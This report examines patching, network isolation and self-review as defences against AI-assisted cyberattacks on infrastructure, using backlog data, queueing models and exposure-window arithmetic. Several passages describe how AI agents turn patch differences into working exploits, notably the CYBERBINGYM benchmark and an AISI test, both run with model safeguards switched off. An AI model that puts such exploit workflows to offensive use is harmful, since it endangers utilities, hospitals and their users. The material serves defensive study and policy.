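# Patching, Network Isolation and Self-Review as Near-Term Defences Against AI-Assisted Cyberattacks

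## The three measures and the argument for them

Patching, network isolation and self-review are three long-established ways of protecting computer systems against intruders. Patching means installing updates that repair faults in software. Network isolation means keeping a network separate from others through which an intruder could enter, and checking now and then that it is still separate. Self-review is an organisation's own check of its defences, as opposed to an audit by outsiders. None of these measures depends on AI, but they have become a matter of AI policy because AI systems now help attackers find and use software faults quickly and cheaply, and because security agencies in several countries have responded by advising organisations to start with the familiar measures they have put off. The advice is most pressing for operators of water, power, hospitals and other infrastructure,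 where an intrusion can stop a physical service.

### Basic terms

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use, such as a programming mistake in a web server or a factory password that nobody changed. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a software update that removes a vulnerability. Patching alone leaves gaps, partly because no update will fix the factory password, which somebody has to notice and change.

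A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has released a patch, so users have nothing to install. An *n-day* is a publicly known vulnerability that has a patch, but some systems have not installed it; the n stands for the number of days since the flaw became public. Attackers can also learn from a new patch by comparing the software before and after the update to work out what the maker repaired, and then attack systems that have not installed it. An organisation's *patching backlog* is the set of known vulnerabilities in its systems for which a fix is available but not yet installed.

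*Information technology* (IT) includes office computers, email servers and billing databases. *Operational technology* (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical processes. A typical example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps or valves. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and other networks. *Segmentation*, a weaker measure, divides a connected network into zones and restricts traffic between them.

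Obscurity used to give OT some protection. Attacking OT took special expertise and effort, which often discouraged hackers, according to the security specialists Alspach (2026) interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*. They think AI is quickly lowering that barrier but also giving defenders new ways to secure OT.

### From an unpatched device to the control room

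To show where each measure acts, suppose a town's water utility lets its engineers work from home through a remote-access device connected to the internet. The device's maker announced a flaw in March and released a patch the same day. By May, the utility has still not installed it, because doing so would lock the engineers out for an evening. An attacker's program scans the internet for devices of this make, finds the utility's unpatched one and exploits the flaw, giving the attacker a foothold in the utility's office network.

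From there, the attacker finds a spreadsheet of passwords in a shared folder, including one for a maintenance account. The official network diagram shows no link between the offices and the treatment plant, but two years ago a contractor installed a server connected to both networks so that managers could see tank levels from their desks. The maintenance password works on that server, which lets the attacker reach the control-room workstation that operators use to command the PLCs. The attacker can then stop a pump or change the dose of a chemical.

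Installing the patch in March would have stopped the attack at the internet-facing device, because the exploit would have failed. Checking the plant's isolation, by tracing cables or trying to reach the control network from an office computer, would have revealed the contractor's server. With that link removed, the attacker could still have stolen billing records but would have had no path to the pumps. Self-review could also have helped, since an inventory would have listed the remote-access device and its overdue patch, and a search for stored passwords would have found the spreadsheet. But self-review stops an attack only if somebody at the utility acts on what it finds.

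The measures also make up for one another's gaps. If the attacker had used a zero-day, there would have been no patch to install, and the lack of a network connection would have mattered even more.

Real attackers may not need to cross an office network, because some controllers can be reached directly from the internet. On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other federal agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. Greig reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026) that the attackers used internet scanning services to find such exposed controllers and prepared AI-generated exploit scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. In July a water industry columnist had warned that utilities were open to attack through exposed PLCs and through the divide between IT and OT. In a later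 column, Water Online's *SWAN Corner*, the same writer judged the scenario "no longer hypothetical".

### What AI now does for attackers

Finding a serious flaw and writing an exploit for it used to take rare expertise and a lot of time, so many flaws sat unused for years. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, explained in April that each new generation of AI models reduces the expertise and time needed. Its example was Claude Mythos, a model that, according to its developer Anthropic, found flaws that had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests. AI is also making exploits easier to write. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously, and Riley's *Google says an AI framework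 turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports that one framework did so without any human involvement. Such agents can also attack many targets in parallel and switch methods when a defence responds, according to the Swiss cyber security agency, as reported in The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft linked to one of these tools, CyberStrikeAI, in which the intruders planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network in a controlled test, with the models' cyber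 safeguards switched off.

Evidence that attackers were using AI came later than evidence that AI could help them. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) had to rely mainly on AI companies' security analyses for evidence of actual attacks. On 3 November British officials still had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its staff said that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that best practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks they had seen (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

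That finding is the most direct support the basic measures have had from recent incidents. However, the NCSC also described the current attack frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that later ones may not be. An agency can judge only the attacks it notices, and it is more likely to notice noisy ones.

### The agencies' advice

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence with one another. On 22 June 2026 the heads of six of their cyber security agencies issued a joint appeal to business leaders, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier AI models to transform both attack and defence, and put the timescale at months, not years. They then asked for five practical actions:

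- Reduce the attack surface: limit unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that have no need of them.
- Accelerate patching, with particular attention to operational systems that have long update cycles.
- Address legacy systems, which their makers no longer support.
- Strengthen control over who can reach critical systems, with strong authentication and regular reviews of permissions.
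- Prepare for incidents by testing response plans and training teams, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

The signatories wrote that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". They acknowledged that breaches "will occur" and said preparation is meant to contain them before they grow into an operational or financial crisis.

The listed actions overlap largely, but not completely, with patching, isolation and self-review. Patching and isolation are both on the list. Several of the actions involve self-review, since leaders are expected to check that their controls would hold in a real incident, and reviewing permissions or rehearsing the response plan helps them do that. The list also includes replacing unsupported equipment and recovering from a breach, which an operator could neglect while doing the other three well.

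The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to adopt a "patch every day" mentality and to reconsider how long they test a patch before installing it. It suggests applying all patches whatever their severity rating, because attackers can chain several minor flaws together and the people who assign ratings may not keep up with the number of new flaws. It also cautions that no strategy gives complete protection. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

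### Newman's essay: restraint and neglect

*Cybersecurity and AI*, an earlier essay for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives a less comfortable account of why the basics matter. Its guest author, Steve Newman, is a software entrepreneur one of whose startups became Google Docs. He wrote it in the weeks after the February 2024 attack that shut down Change Healthcare, the largest clearing house for medical bills in the United States.

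Newman begins by observing that government reports have documented extensive vulnerabilities in power, water, ports and communications, yet attacks do not routinely bring these services down. He argues that the parties able to do it have mostly chosen not to, and he calls the damage they could already do but hold back from a "cyberattack overhang". His main example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation in which, according to US agencies, hackers infiltrated American infrastructure networks so that they could disrupt them later. Newman argues that AI could bring about this damage by giving the same ability to groups that fear retaliation less than states do. The difficulty of proving who carried out an attack adds to the risk.

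The restraint thesis is an inference from attacks that did not happen, and the same record has another possible explanation, which is that breaking into a plant's network may be much easier than causing serious damage once inside. Events since then have not shown which explanation is right. A wave of attacks had reached infrastructure by August 2026, when Sabin wrote *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026). In cases reported that November, AI-assisted intruders got into two Swiss infrastructure operators but caused no major disruption, as The Hacker News noted. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. That is some comfort about existing attackers, but Newman worries mostly about new ones.

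The other half of the Center for AI Safety essay concerns defenders. Newman grants that progress could in principle favour them, because a system without vulnerabilities would leave even an ideal attacker with no way in. But better defensive techniques do nothing for people who do not keep up to date. Newman recalls that in 2017 anyone could open a sensitive application at the credit-reporting company Equifax by typing "admin" as both user name and password. He also cites a report by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which found that most of the problems it detected were not fixed within the same year. CISA sometimes needs a subpoena just to learn who owns a vulnerable infrastructure system. Carelessness is only part of the reason. Staff forget that a system exists, or its manufacturer has gone out of business. Regulation can make it hard to update a medical device, and new software may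 need testing alongside everything it connects to.

This leads Newman to a different emphasis from the agencies'. The Five Eyes appeal asks the leaders of each organisation to do better. Newman doubts that millions of separate people will ever all follow best practice, and would move much of the burden to specialists: defenders who scan the whole internet for weak systems, and cloud and network suppliers who build protection in. The two positions partly overlap, as the Australian Signals Directorate also suggests using reputable cloud services to shift the work of patching elsewhere.

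### The argument in four premises

To hold that patching, isolation and self-review are enough for the present, one has to accept four things.

1. **Much of today's exposure comes from known, fixable weaknesses.** The NCSC's account of recent attacks is a claim of this kind. What matters is how much of the danger lies in old flaws, open connections and bad passwords, and how much in flaws that nobody has yet found or fixed.

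2. **Operators can fix these weaknesses now with existing means.** The agencies' advice presupposes it. Newman's list of forgotten systems, vanished manufacturers and regulated devices is a list of places where it might fail, and infrastructure has many of them.

3. **The fixes work against AI-assisted attackers too.** The reasoning is that AI models find flaws that already exist and do not create them, so a flaw that a patch has removed is gone for any attacker, human or machine. An agent that meets a closed door can, however, try the next one within seconds, and the premise requires that the remaining doors hold as well.

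4. **The remaining risk is tolerable until AI-based defensive tools are widespread.** These are AI systems that find flaws, write or install fixes, or detect and stop intruders. The premise depends on how long the wait lasts and on what a successful attack would do in the meantime.

The agencies' case for starting with the basics rests on the claims about known weaknesses, feasible fixes and fixes that hold. To conclude that the basics are enough, they would also need the claim about tolerable risk, which the Five Eyes signatories do not make. They urge organisations to use AI in their own defence now. However, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*,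 2026).

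## How large patching backlogs are and why they grow

Organisations patched more in 2025 than in any earlier year on record, but they still fell further behind. This suggests that they can't fix their known weaknesses fast enough with existing means.

### What belongs in a backlog

A patching backlog includes only flaws for which a fix already exists. Security teams usually count it in *instances*, where an instance is one flaw on one machine. A hospital that has not fixed a browser flaw on 500 laptops has 500 instances, and one automatic update might remove them all overnight.

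Scanning tools produce lists of findings that mix the backlog with other things. Suppose a scan of the town water utility described earlier turns up three problems:

- The remote-access device lacks its March patch. This is backlog in the plainest sense, and anyone on the internet can attack it.
- A reporting server lacks a patch for a web service that the staff switched off years ago. This also belongs to the backlog, but an attacker cannot reach the flaw unless somebody turns the service on again.
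- A controller has a flaw for which its maker has released no patch. The utility has nothing to install, so the flaw is not backlog, however dangerous it may be. What the utility needs here is a compensating control, a protection put around a system that cannot be patched, such as a firewall rule that blocks traffic to the controller.

A count of open findings would score each of these as one. It would also rate the hospital with 500 unpatched laptops as far less secure than a neighbour whose only open flaw is on the device that guards its network. Severity scores help only a little, because they rate the flaw without accounting for the machine's place in the network. Abdullahi (2026) points out in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system and how losing that system would affect the business.

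There is some evidence that old, serious flaws contribute more to cyber incidents than slow average patching does. The credit-rating agency Moody's, in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), compared industries by the share of organisations that had left an exploited flaw open for at least 45 days in February 2024. Industries with a higher share had more cyber incidents over the next two years. The agency found no clear relationship between incidents and average patching speed, which it explains by arguing that breaches tend to come from a few serious flaws that stay open for a long time. Because the comparison is between whole industries, another factor could explain the result. For example, organisations with many internet-facing systems have more old flaws and also offer attackers more targets.

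### How much organisations leave unpatched

Most measurements focus on the KEV catalogue, CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. In February 2026 it had about 1,500 entries, out of more than 320,000 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Each entry includes clear instructions for a remedy. Organisations ought to patch these vulnerabilities more promptly than any others.

According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, organisations fully remediated only 26% of vulnerabilities in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reported that the sample covered more than 13,000 organisations, and that the median number of KEV vulnerabilities each had to patch rose by about half, from 11.

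The 26% counts only fully remediated flaws, so one forgotten server is presumably enough to exclude a flaw, even if staff have patched every other machine. Patching rates look much better when each instance of a flaw is counted separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives the figures that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's report, drawn from more than a billion patching records. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the instances were still open, and 9% stayed open much longer. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it was nine days.

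Moody's found slower patching when it used internet scans by its affiliate Bitsight to study about 9,500 companies, banks and public bodies whose debt it rates. Half of the KEV flaws that the scans detected were still visible after 87 days. The figure was 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation and 59 days for flaws used in ransomware attacks. Around 60% of the organisations had at least one KEV flaw at some point in 2025, and more than a quarter had one that stayed visible for over a year.

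In October 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) covered a new Moody's report that repeated the 87-day figure. The report used the same February 2026 scan data, so it does not show what happened to patching over the summer. The measured time runs from when Bitsight first detects a flaw, which can be days or weeks after its disclosure, until the flaw is no longer visible. A flaw can stop being visible because the organisation installed the patch, blocked access or unplugged the machine.

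The three figures therefore measure different things. Nine days is how long one machine waits for a patch, 43 days is how long an organisation takes to deal with a flaw everywhere, and 87 days is how long a flaw remains visible from the internet. Qualys's customers are also probably more diligent than most, since they have bought a tool for managing vulnerabilities.

In the Moody's data, fewer than a third of utilities had an old KEV flaw visible in a typical month, compared with more than 60% of telecommunications companies and educational institutions. That is somewhat encouraging for infrastructure, but Bitsight tracks only about 35% of the KEV catalogue, and an outside scan cannot detect a control network behind a company's firewall. A utility could do well on this measure even if its treatment plant ran on software that nobody had updated in ten years.

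Small organisations seem to patch less systematically. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 34% of businesses and 20% of charities have a policy of applying security updates within 14 days. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. Medium and large businesses were more likely than average to have such a policy. The share that actually patches within two weeks could be lower, if organisations ignore their own policies, or higher, if computers update automatically at organisations without one.

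Weaknesses that can be fixed without a patch don't appear in a patching backlog, but they can last even longer. Verizon found that outside suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions in their cloud accounts.

### The backlog as a queue

A patching backlog grows when new findings arrive faster than a team can fix them. As an illustration with invented numbers, an organisation that has no backlog on 1 January, receives 120 new findings a month and has enough staff to fix 100 would add 20 findings to its backlog each month. If AI-assisted searching then doubled the number of new findings and the staff stayed the same, the backlog would grow by 140 a month.

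| | 120 arrivals a month | 240 arrivals a month |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog after 1 month | 20 | 140 |
| Backlog after 6 months | 120 | 840 |
| Backlog after 12 months | 240 | 1,680 |
| Wait for a finding that arrives at the end of the year | 2.4 months | 16.8 months |

Arrivals doubled, but the backlog grew seven times as fast because its growth depends on the gap between arrivals and capacity, which rose from 20 to 140. A modest rise in discoveries will therefore suddenly overwhelm a team that runs close to its limit, while a team with plenty of slack may hardly notice it. With capacity for 250 a month, the organisation would have no lasting backlog in either column.

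A one-off clean-up does not last. If the organisation in the first column hired contractors in December to fix all 240 outstanding findings, it would have 240 again by the following December. To keep the queue from growing, it needs permanent capacity to fix 120 findings a month, or 240 a month after the doubling.

The waiting times assume that the team handles findings in order of arrival, but a sensible team would fix the most urgent ones first. If only 10 of the 240 monthly findings are urgent, the team can fix those at once and let the rest wait. The backlog would still reach 1,680, but it would be much less dangerous as long as the team had correctly identified the urgent findings.

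Abbasi's figures suggest that organisations are closing a larger share of their exploited flaws within a month than they were four years earlier, but are left with a much larger backlog. The number of KEV instances in the Qualys data rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over those four years. The number still open after four weeks rose about sixfold, from 31 million to 184 million, even though the share still open fell from about 45% to 35%. That share had been as low as 27% in 2024.

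Some of that growth may be an artefact of measurement. CISA added only about 20 flaws a month to the catalogue in 2025, so much of the rise probably comes from each flaw affecting more machines, or from Qualys scanning more machines. Verizon's count for the median organisation is less open to this objection. It rose by half in a single year, which is a much smaller increase than Qualys's but still more than most security departments could match by hiring.

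Patching flaws before they are listed as exploited has not solved the problem either. In 2025 organisations patched 63.7 million instances before CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, 30% more than the year before. But total KEV instances grew by 78%, so the share patched in advance dropped from 16.6% to 12.1%. Verizon's analysts suspect that they have measured something like a limit on how fast organisations can patch. Even the best organisations fix only 30–40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection, according to a passage from Verizon's full report that Tod Beardsley quotes in a piece for the security firm runZero. Beardsley, who used to run a vulnerability response section at CISA, concludes that organisations have to choose what to patch based on where a system sits and how far an attacker must go to reach it.

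Abbasi concludes instead that only automated patching at machine speed can close the gap. Both men recommend what their firms sell. Abbasi's firm, Qualys, sells products for automated patching, and Beardsley's sells tools for finding out which systems a company has. The data support the claim that current practice has reached its limit, but they provide little evidence of how well automatic patching would work where a faulty update could stop a pump or an infusion device.

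### Faghani's model

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the patching queue mathematically. Unlike the simple arithmetic, the model accounts for how overload affects a team's judgement and how an intruder moves from one unpatched system to the next.

The model begins with arrivals. Every system contains a pool of undiscovered flaws, *U*, which new code and configuration changes keep refilling. Researchers and tools find these flaws at a base rate *λ*, which is higher for systems with more exposed services and for organisations that search more thoroughly. AI multiplies the rate by a factor *k*. Only a fraction *θ* of the discoveries needs action, so new work arrives at the rate

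*a* = *θ* × *k* × *λ* × *U*.

The organisation can fix at most *μ* flaws in the same period. Its backlog is stable if, over the long run, average arrivals stay below average capacity (*a* < *μ*). Over a short period in which the pool hardly changes, the most acceleration a team can handle is *μ* / (*θ* × *λ* × *U*), its capacity divided by its present workload. A team that can fix 100 flaws a month and now receives 50 can just about keep up if arrivals double. The team in the example above, with 120 arrivals and capacity for 100, was already over its limit before AI had any effect.

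If nobody introduced new software flaws, AI-assisted searching would eventually find all the existing ones and the surge in discoveries would end. But organisations keep adding flaws as they release and update software, so the rate of discovery settles at a level that depends on how fast new flaws are added and how many flaws people remove by other means, such as retiring old systems. Whether the rise in patching work is temporary or lasting therefore depends partly on whether new software contains fewer flaws than old software did.

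Next comes triage, the work of checking findings, deciding who should deal with them and ranking them by urgency. Let *L* be the number of arrivals divided by the number that the staff can properly assess. Up to *L* = 1, triage works well. Above that, its quality *Q* falls according to the formula

*Q* = 1 / (1 + *γ* × (*L* − 1)),

where *γ* sets how badly overload hurts. With *γ* = 1 and twice as many findings as the staff can assess, quality drops to one half, and the model then treats the same backlog as twice as dangerous, because urgent flaws get stuck behind trivial ones. Faghani chose this formula for its simplicity and did not fit it to observations of real teams, but reports that other curves of the same general kind gave similar results in preliminary checks.

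When attackers work faster, the same patching delay leaves an organisation exposed for longer. In the model, a flaw is exploitable from when a reliable exploit exists until the organisation fixes it. If a team needs 40 days to fix a flaw and attackers need 30 to build a reliable exploit, the exposure window is 10 days. If AI halves the attackers' time to 15 days, the window grows to 25.

The last part of Faghani's model describes how an intrusion spreads through an organisation's network. Each link between systems has a strength between 0 and 1, depending on how easily an intruder could use it. A shared administrator password makes a link stronger, and segmentation makes it weaker. The risk to a system from a compromised neighbour grows with the strength of the link and with the system's own backlog. An intrusion dies out if defenders contain compromised systems faster than those systems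 infect others. Otherwise, it can spread through the network. A backlog makes every system easier to infect, so an intrusion can spread with less connection between systems. A large backlog may therefore lead to only local damage in a well-segmented network, although even a small one can be dangerous if systems are tightly connected.

### Faster patching or segmentation?

Faghani then simulated a network of 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with AI making discovery eight times as fast. A few hubs in the network had very many connections, as a company's central login server does. Faghani compared four cases: no additional defence, doubled patching capacity, a 60% cut in the strength of every link, and both measures together. The results for each case were averaged over 32 trials.

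| Defence | Backlog per system | Compromised share, weighted by importance | Largest compromised cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled patching capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.548 |

Lower is better in every column. The largest compromised cluster was 0.838 without extra defences. Segmentation reduced it by about 0.05 and faster patching by about 0.25.

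These results contradict the paper's summary. The abstract states that segmentation can reduce the spread of compromise more than faster patching does in networks dominated by hubs, and the discussion makes the same claim about overall risk. In the hub-dominated network that Faghani tested, faster patching did much better on both measures, by margins far larger than the statistical error. The abstract's other main claim, that the two work best together, holds for the compromised share and the cluster size. However, adding segmentation to faster patching lowered the compromised share only from 0.657 to 0.623.

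The model's equations suggest why faster patching worked better than segmentation. Segmentation does not change the backlog, which averaged about 0.88 unresolved flaws per system without faster patching. Doubling patching capacity cut this to 0.33. By Faghani's formula, that lowers a system's susceptibility to its neighbours by roughly 57%, almost as much as segmentation's 60% cut in the strength of the links. Unlike segmentation, faster patching also protects each system against direct attack.

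This evidence is too weak to justify replacing "segment first" with "patch first". The data are synthetic: Faghani invented the systems, the links and the rates, and presents the simulation as a check on how the model behaves, not as a measurement of real risk. There is also no reason to think that doubling patching capacity costs an organisation the same as weakening every link by 60%, and a hospital with hundreds of old devices may be unable to double its capacity at any price. The simulated segmentation weakened every link equally and removed none, so it did not test measures such as removing the only link between a utility's offices and its treatment plant. The paper does support the more modest point that backlog and connection make each other worse. Even the best combination left more than 60% of the network's weighted value compromised, so doubling capacity was far too little against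 an eightfold rise in discoveries.

### The surge of 2026

Verizon's data showing a decline in patching run from October 2024 to November 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Organisations already had more flaws than they could patch when the number of discoveries rose sharply.

On 1 May 2026, the NCSC warned of a "patch wave" stemming from technical debt, the insecure and outdated code that software makers have accumulated over decades by putting quick releases ahead of sound products. AI lets skilled people find the flaws in that code much faster, The Record reported, and the makers then have to release fixes in quick succession. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's technology chief, expected a "forced correction" across every type of software, including commercial and open-source products, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s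 NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic's Glasswing programme, the best-known effort of this kind, accounts for only 442 of the records, or about 0.5%, so the rest of the AI-assisted discoveries come from many other researchers and firms.

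Most of the acceleration is recent. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of vulnerability data, shows 57,883 records for the first eight months of the year, or around 240 a day. Comparing this with CVE.ICU's total for mid-November implies more than 500 a day since the end of August, though the estimate is rough because it combines two trackers. Some of the longer-term growth comes from the fact that more organisations are now authorised to issue vulnerability identifiers, but that is unlikely to explain a doubling within a few months.

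Microsoft's monthly updates show the same trend from the supplier's side. Poireault notes that the company broke its own record for the number of fixes in three consecutive months, and in October it fixed more than 1,400 flaws.

These totals don't measure how much work an organisation faces, because it has to deal only with flaws in products it uses. Attackers also exploit only about 1.4% of all flaws, though because that share has stayed steady, twice as many flaws still means twice as many exploited ones. Makers also bundle their fixes, so users did not have 271 separate jobs to do when Mozilla announced that it had repaired 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, all found with Claude Mythos. For a company whose laptops update themselves, a month with 1,400 fixes may be little more work than a month with 100. The surge creates the most work for organisations that must test each update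 by hand, or whose systems come from hundreds of different suppliers.

Software makers also have a queue, because they must check incoming reports of flaws before they can write patches. AI produces these reports far faster than people can assess them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames this overload for the closure of reporting programmes at cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and at HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for others. While a genuine report waits, users have no patch to install, and the flaw does not appear in anyone's patching backlog.

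For the patch wave, the NCSC advises organisations to turn on automatic updates, especially those that do not interrupt service, which lets them install more patches without adding staff. Where they cannot patch everything, they should start with systems that face the internet and work inwards. They should also replace old systems that no longer receive patches, so that those systems stop adding to the backlog. Operators of water plants and factories are least able to do this quickly because, as Moody's observes, they have to test updates at length and fit them around maintenance windows, and for some older equipment no update exists.

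## How quickly flaws are exploited, and which patches to install first

An organisation that cannot install every patch at once has to prioritise, and a sensible order depends on how soon attackers are likely to exploit each flaw. AI is shortening that time, which affects organisations that patch slowly very differently from those that patch fast.

### The exposure window

A simple formula gives the exposure window, the time from the first working exploit to the fix. Let *I* be the day on which an organisation installs the patch and *E* the day on which attackers first have a working exploit, both counted from the patch's release. Then

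exposure window = max(0, *I* − *E*).

If installation comes first, the window is zero.

Suppose attackers have an exploit on day 5 and an organisation installs the patch on day 30. Its systems are exposed for 25 days. If AI lets the attackers develop the exploit by day 1, the exposure lasts 29 days. For an organisation that installs the patch on day 5, the faster exploit increases the exposure from zero to four days.

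Both organisations are exposed for four more days. That is a 16% increase for the slow one, while the fast one has lost the protection its speed used to provide. Faster exploits are therefore worst for organisations that were patching quickly. Slow patchers still gain by speeding up, since each day they cut from their patching time is one less day of exposure, until they patch by the time the exploit appears.

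The risk depends on how many attackers are trying as well as on how quickly they exploit flaws. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) separate four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Their estimates suggest that AI adds to the risk through all four, though they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

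Suppose that an exposed system suffers on average one successful attack per 50 days of exposure, and that attacks come at random. Faster exploits lengthen the slow organisation's window from 25 days to 29, which raises its chance of a break-in from 39% to 44%. If AI also triples the number of attackers, the chance rises to 82%. The fast organisation's chance rises from zero to 8%, or to 21% with three times as many attackers. So for slow patchers, additional attackers increase the risk more than faster exploits do.

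### What a patch gives away

Most patches reach users as compiled machine instructions rather than source code, but an attacker can still compare the old version with the new one. If the new version checks the length of an incoming message before storing it and the old one does not, the old one probably mishandles messages that are too long. The attacker now knows where the flaw is and what kind of input to try. With open-source software, the changed lines of source code are also public.

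A vague release note does not stop attackers from comparing the old and new versions of a program to look for the repair, but it gives companies no reason to hurry to install the update. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (Massacci and Di Tizio, 2023) gives the example of a WhatsApp update that repaired a critical flaw used by the spyware company NSO Group. The update's release note mentioned only that users could now see stickers in full size.

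Labour used to be the main obstacle for attackers. An update contains many changes unrelated to security, and a specialist could spend days or weeks finding the relevant one and building an exploit. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents do this work, using 100 tasks built from real flaws in 53 widely used open-source projects. The median repair changed about 1,000 lines of source code in 30 files.

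In each task, an agent received the vulnerable program and the patched one, both compiled and stripped of the names that programmers give to their functions. It had no source code, no description of the flaw and no web search. It did have standard tools for analysing programs, and could connect to a separate machine running the vulnerable version. The researchers scored two things:

- **Finding the flaw.** The agent had to submit an input that triggered the expected failure in the old version but not in the patched one.
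- **Exploiting it.** The agent had to break into the separate machine and read a secret file. The researchers then went through the agent's steps by hand and rejected any success that came from a shortcut in the test environment.

| Agent and model | Found the flaw | Working exploit | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28 | 2.1 hours |
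| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38 | 5.8 hours |

Each working exploit from Codex cost about $140, including failed attempts. Successful attempts usually take hours, so an exploit on day 1 is realistic for the flaws Codex can handle. On 20 of the tasks, its success rate rose from about 12% with one attempt to 25% with three.

Having the patch helped the agents find and exploit flaws. On 20 tasks that Codex tried both with and without the patched program, the patch raised the share of flaws it found from 55% to 90%, and the share it exploited from 10% to 25%. Exploits rose only from two to five, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also read the agents' steps and found that in 17 of the 26 successful runs by Codex and Claude, a difference between the patched and unpatched versions led directly to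 the flaw that the agent exploited.

In these laboratory tests, Wijayadi and colleagues used old flaws, included only errors in how programs handle memory, and switched off the models' safeguards. They did not measure how soon attackers exploit newly patched flaws in practice. The team also rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, this time with standard defences against memory attacks. Codex still found 15 of the flaws but exploited only two, although some of that drop comes from chance variation between runs. On the other hand, all three models are older than the GPT-6 models that AISI tested.

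### Exploitation before the patch

Time-to-exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation, and it is negative if exploitation came first. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Mandiant is Google's incident-response firm) reports that Google's threat analysts measured an average of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, and estimate −7 days for 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) takes the last figure to mean that exploitation routinely happens before a patch exists.

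Patching can still be in time for most flaws when the average is below zero, because a few flaws exploited long before their patches can pull the average down. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 56 days before the patch and seven flaws 14 days after it. The average is −7 days, yet an organisation that installed every patch within two weeks would have fixed seven of the ten flaws before attackers exploited them.

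The average also counts only the first known attack on each flaw, but a patch protects against all the later ones. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a document-sharing system, before there was a patch, and at least three more did so afterwards. An organisation that patched at once was still exposed to the early groups but protected from the others. In the formula, if *E* is −7, installing the patch on the day of release leaves a window of seven days, and installing it on day 30 leaves one of 37.

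A flaw that has been exploited is most likely to be exploited again in the weeks that follow. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that this chance falls by about half after 30 days, by half again after 90 days and by half once more after about nine months. After a year, the flaw is no more likely to be in use than one that nobody has ever exploited. This is a strong reason to patch recently exploited flaws first, but a weaker reason to ignore older ones, since Moody's found that industries that leave exploited flaws open for longer go on to have more incidents.

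### How breaches begin

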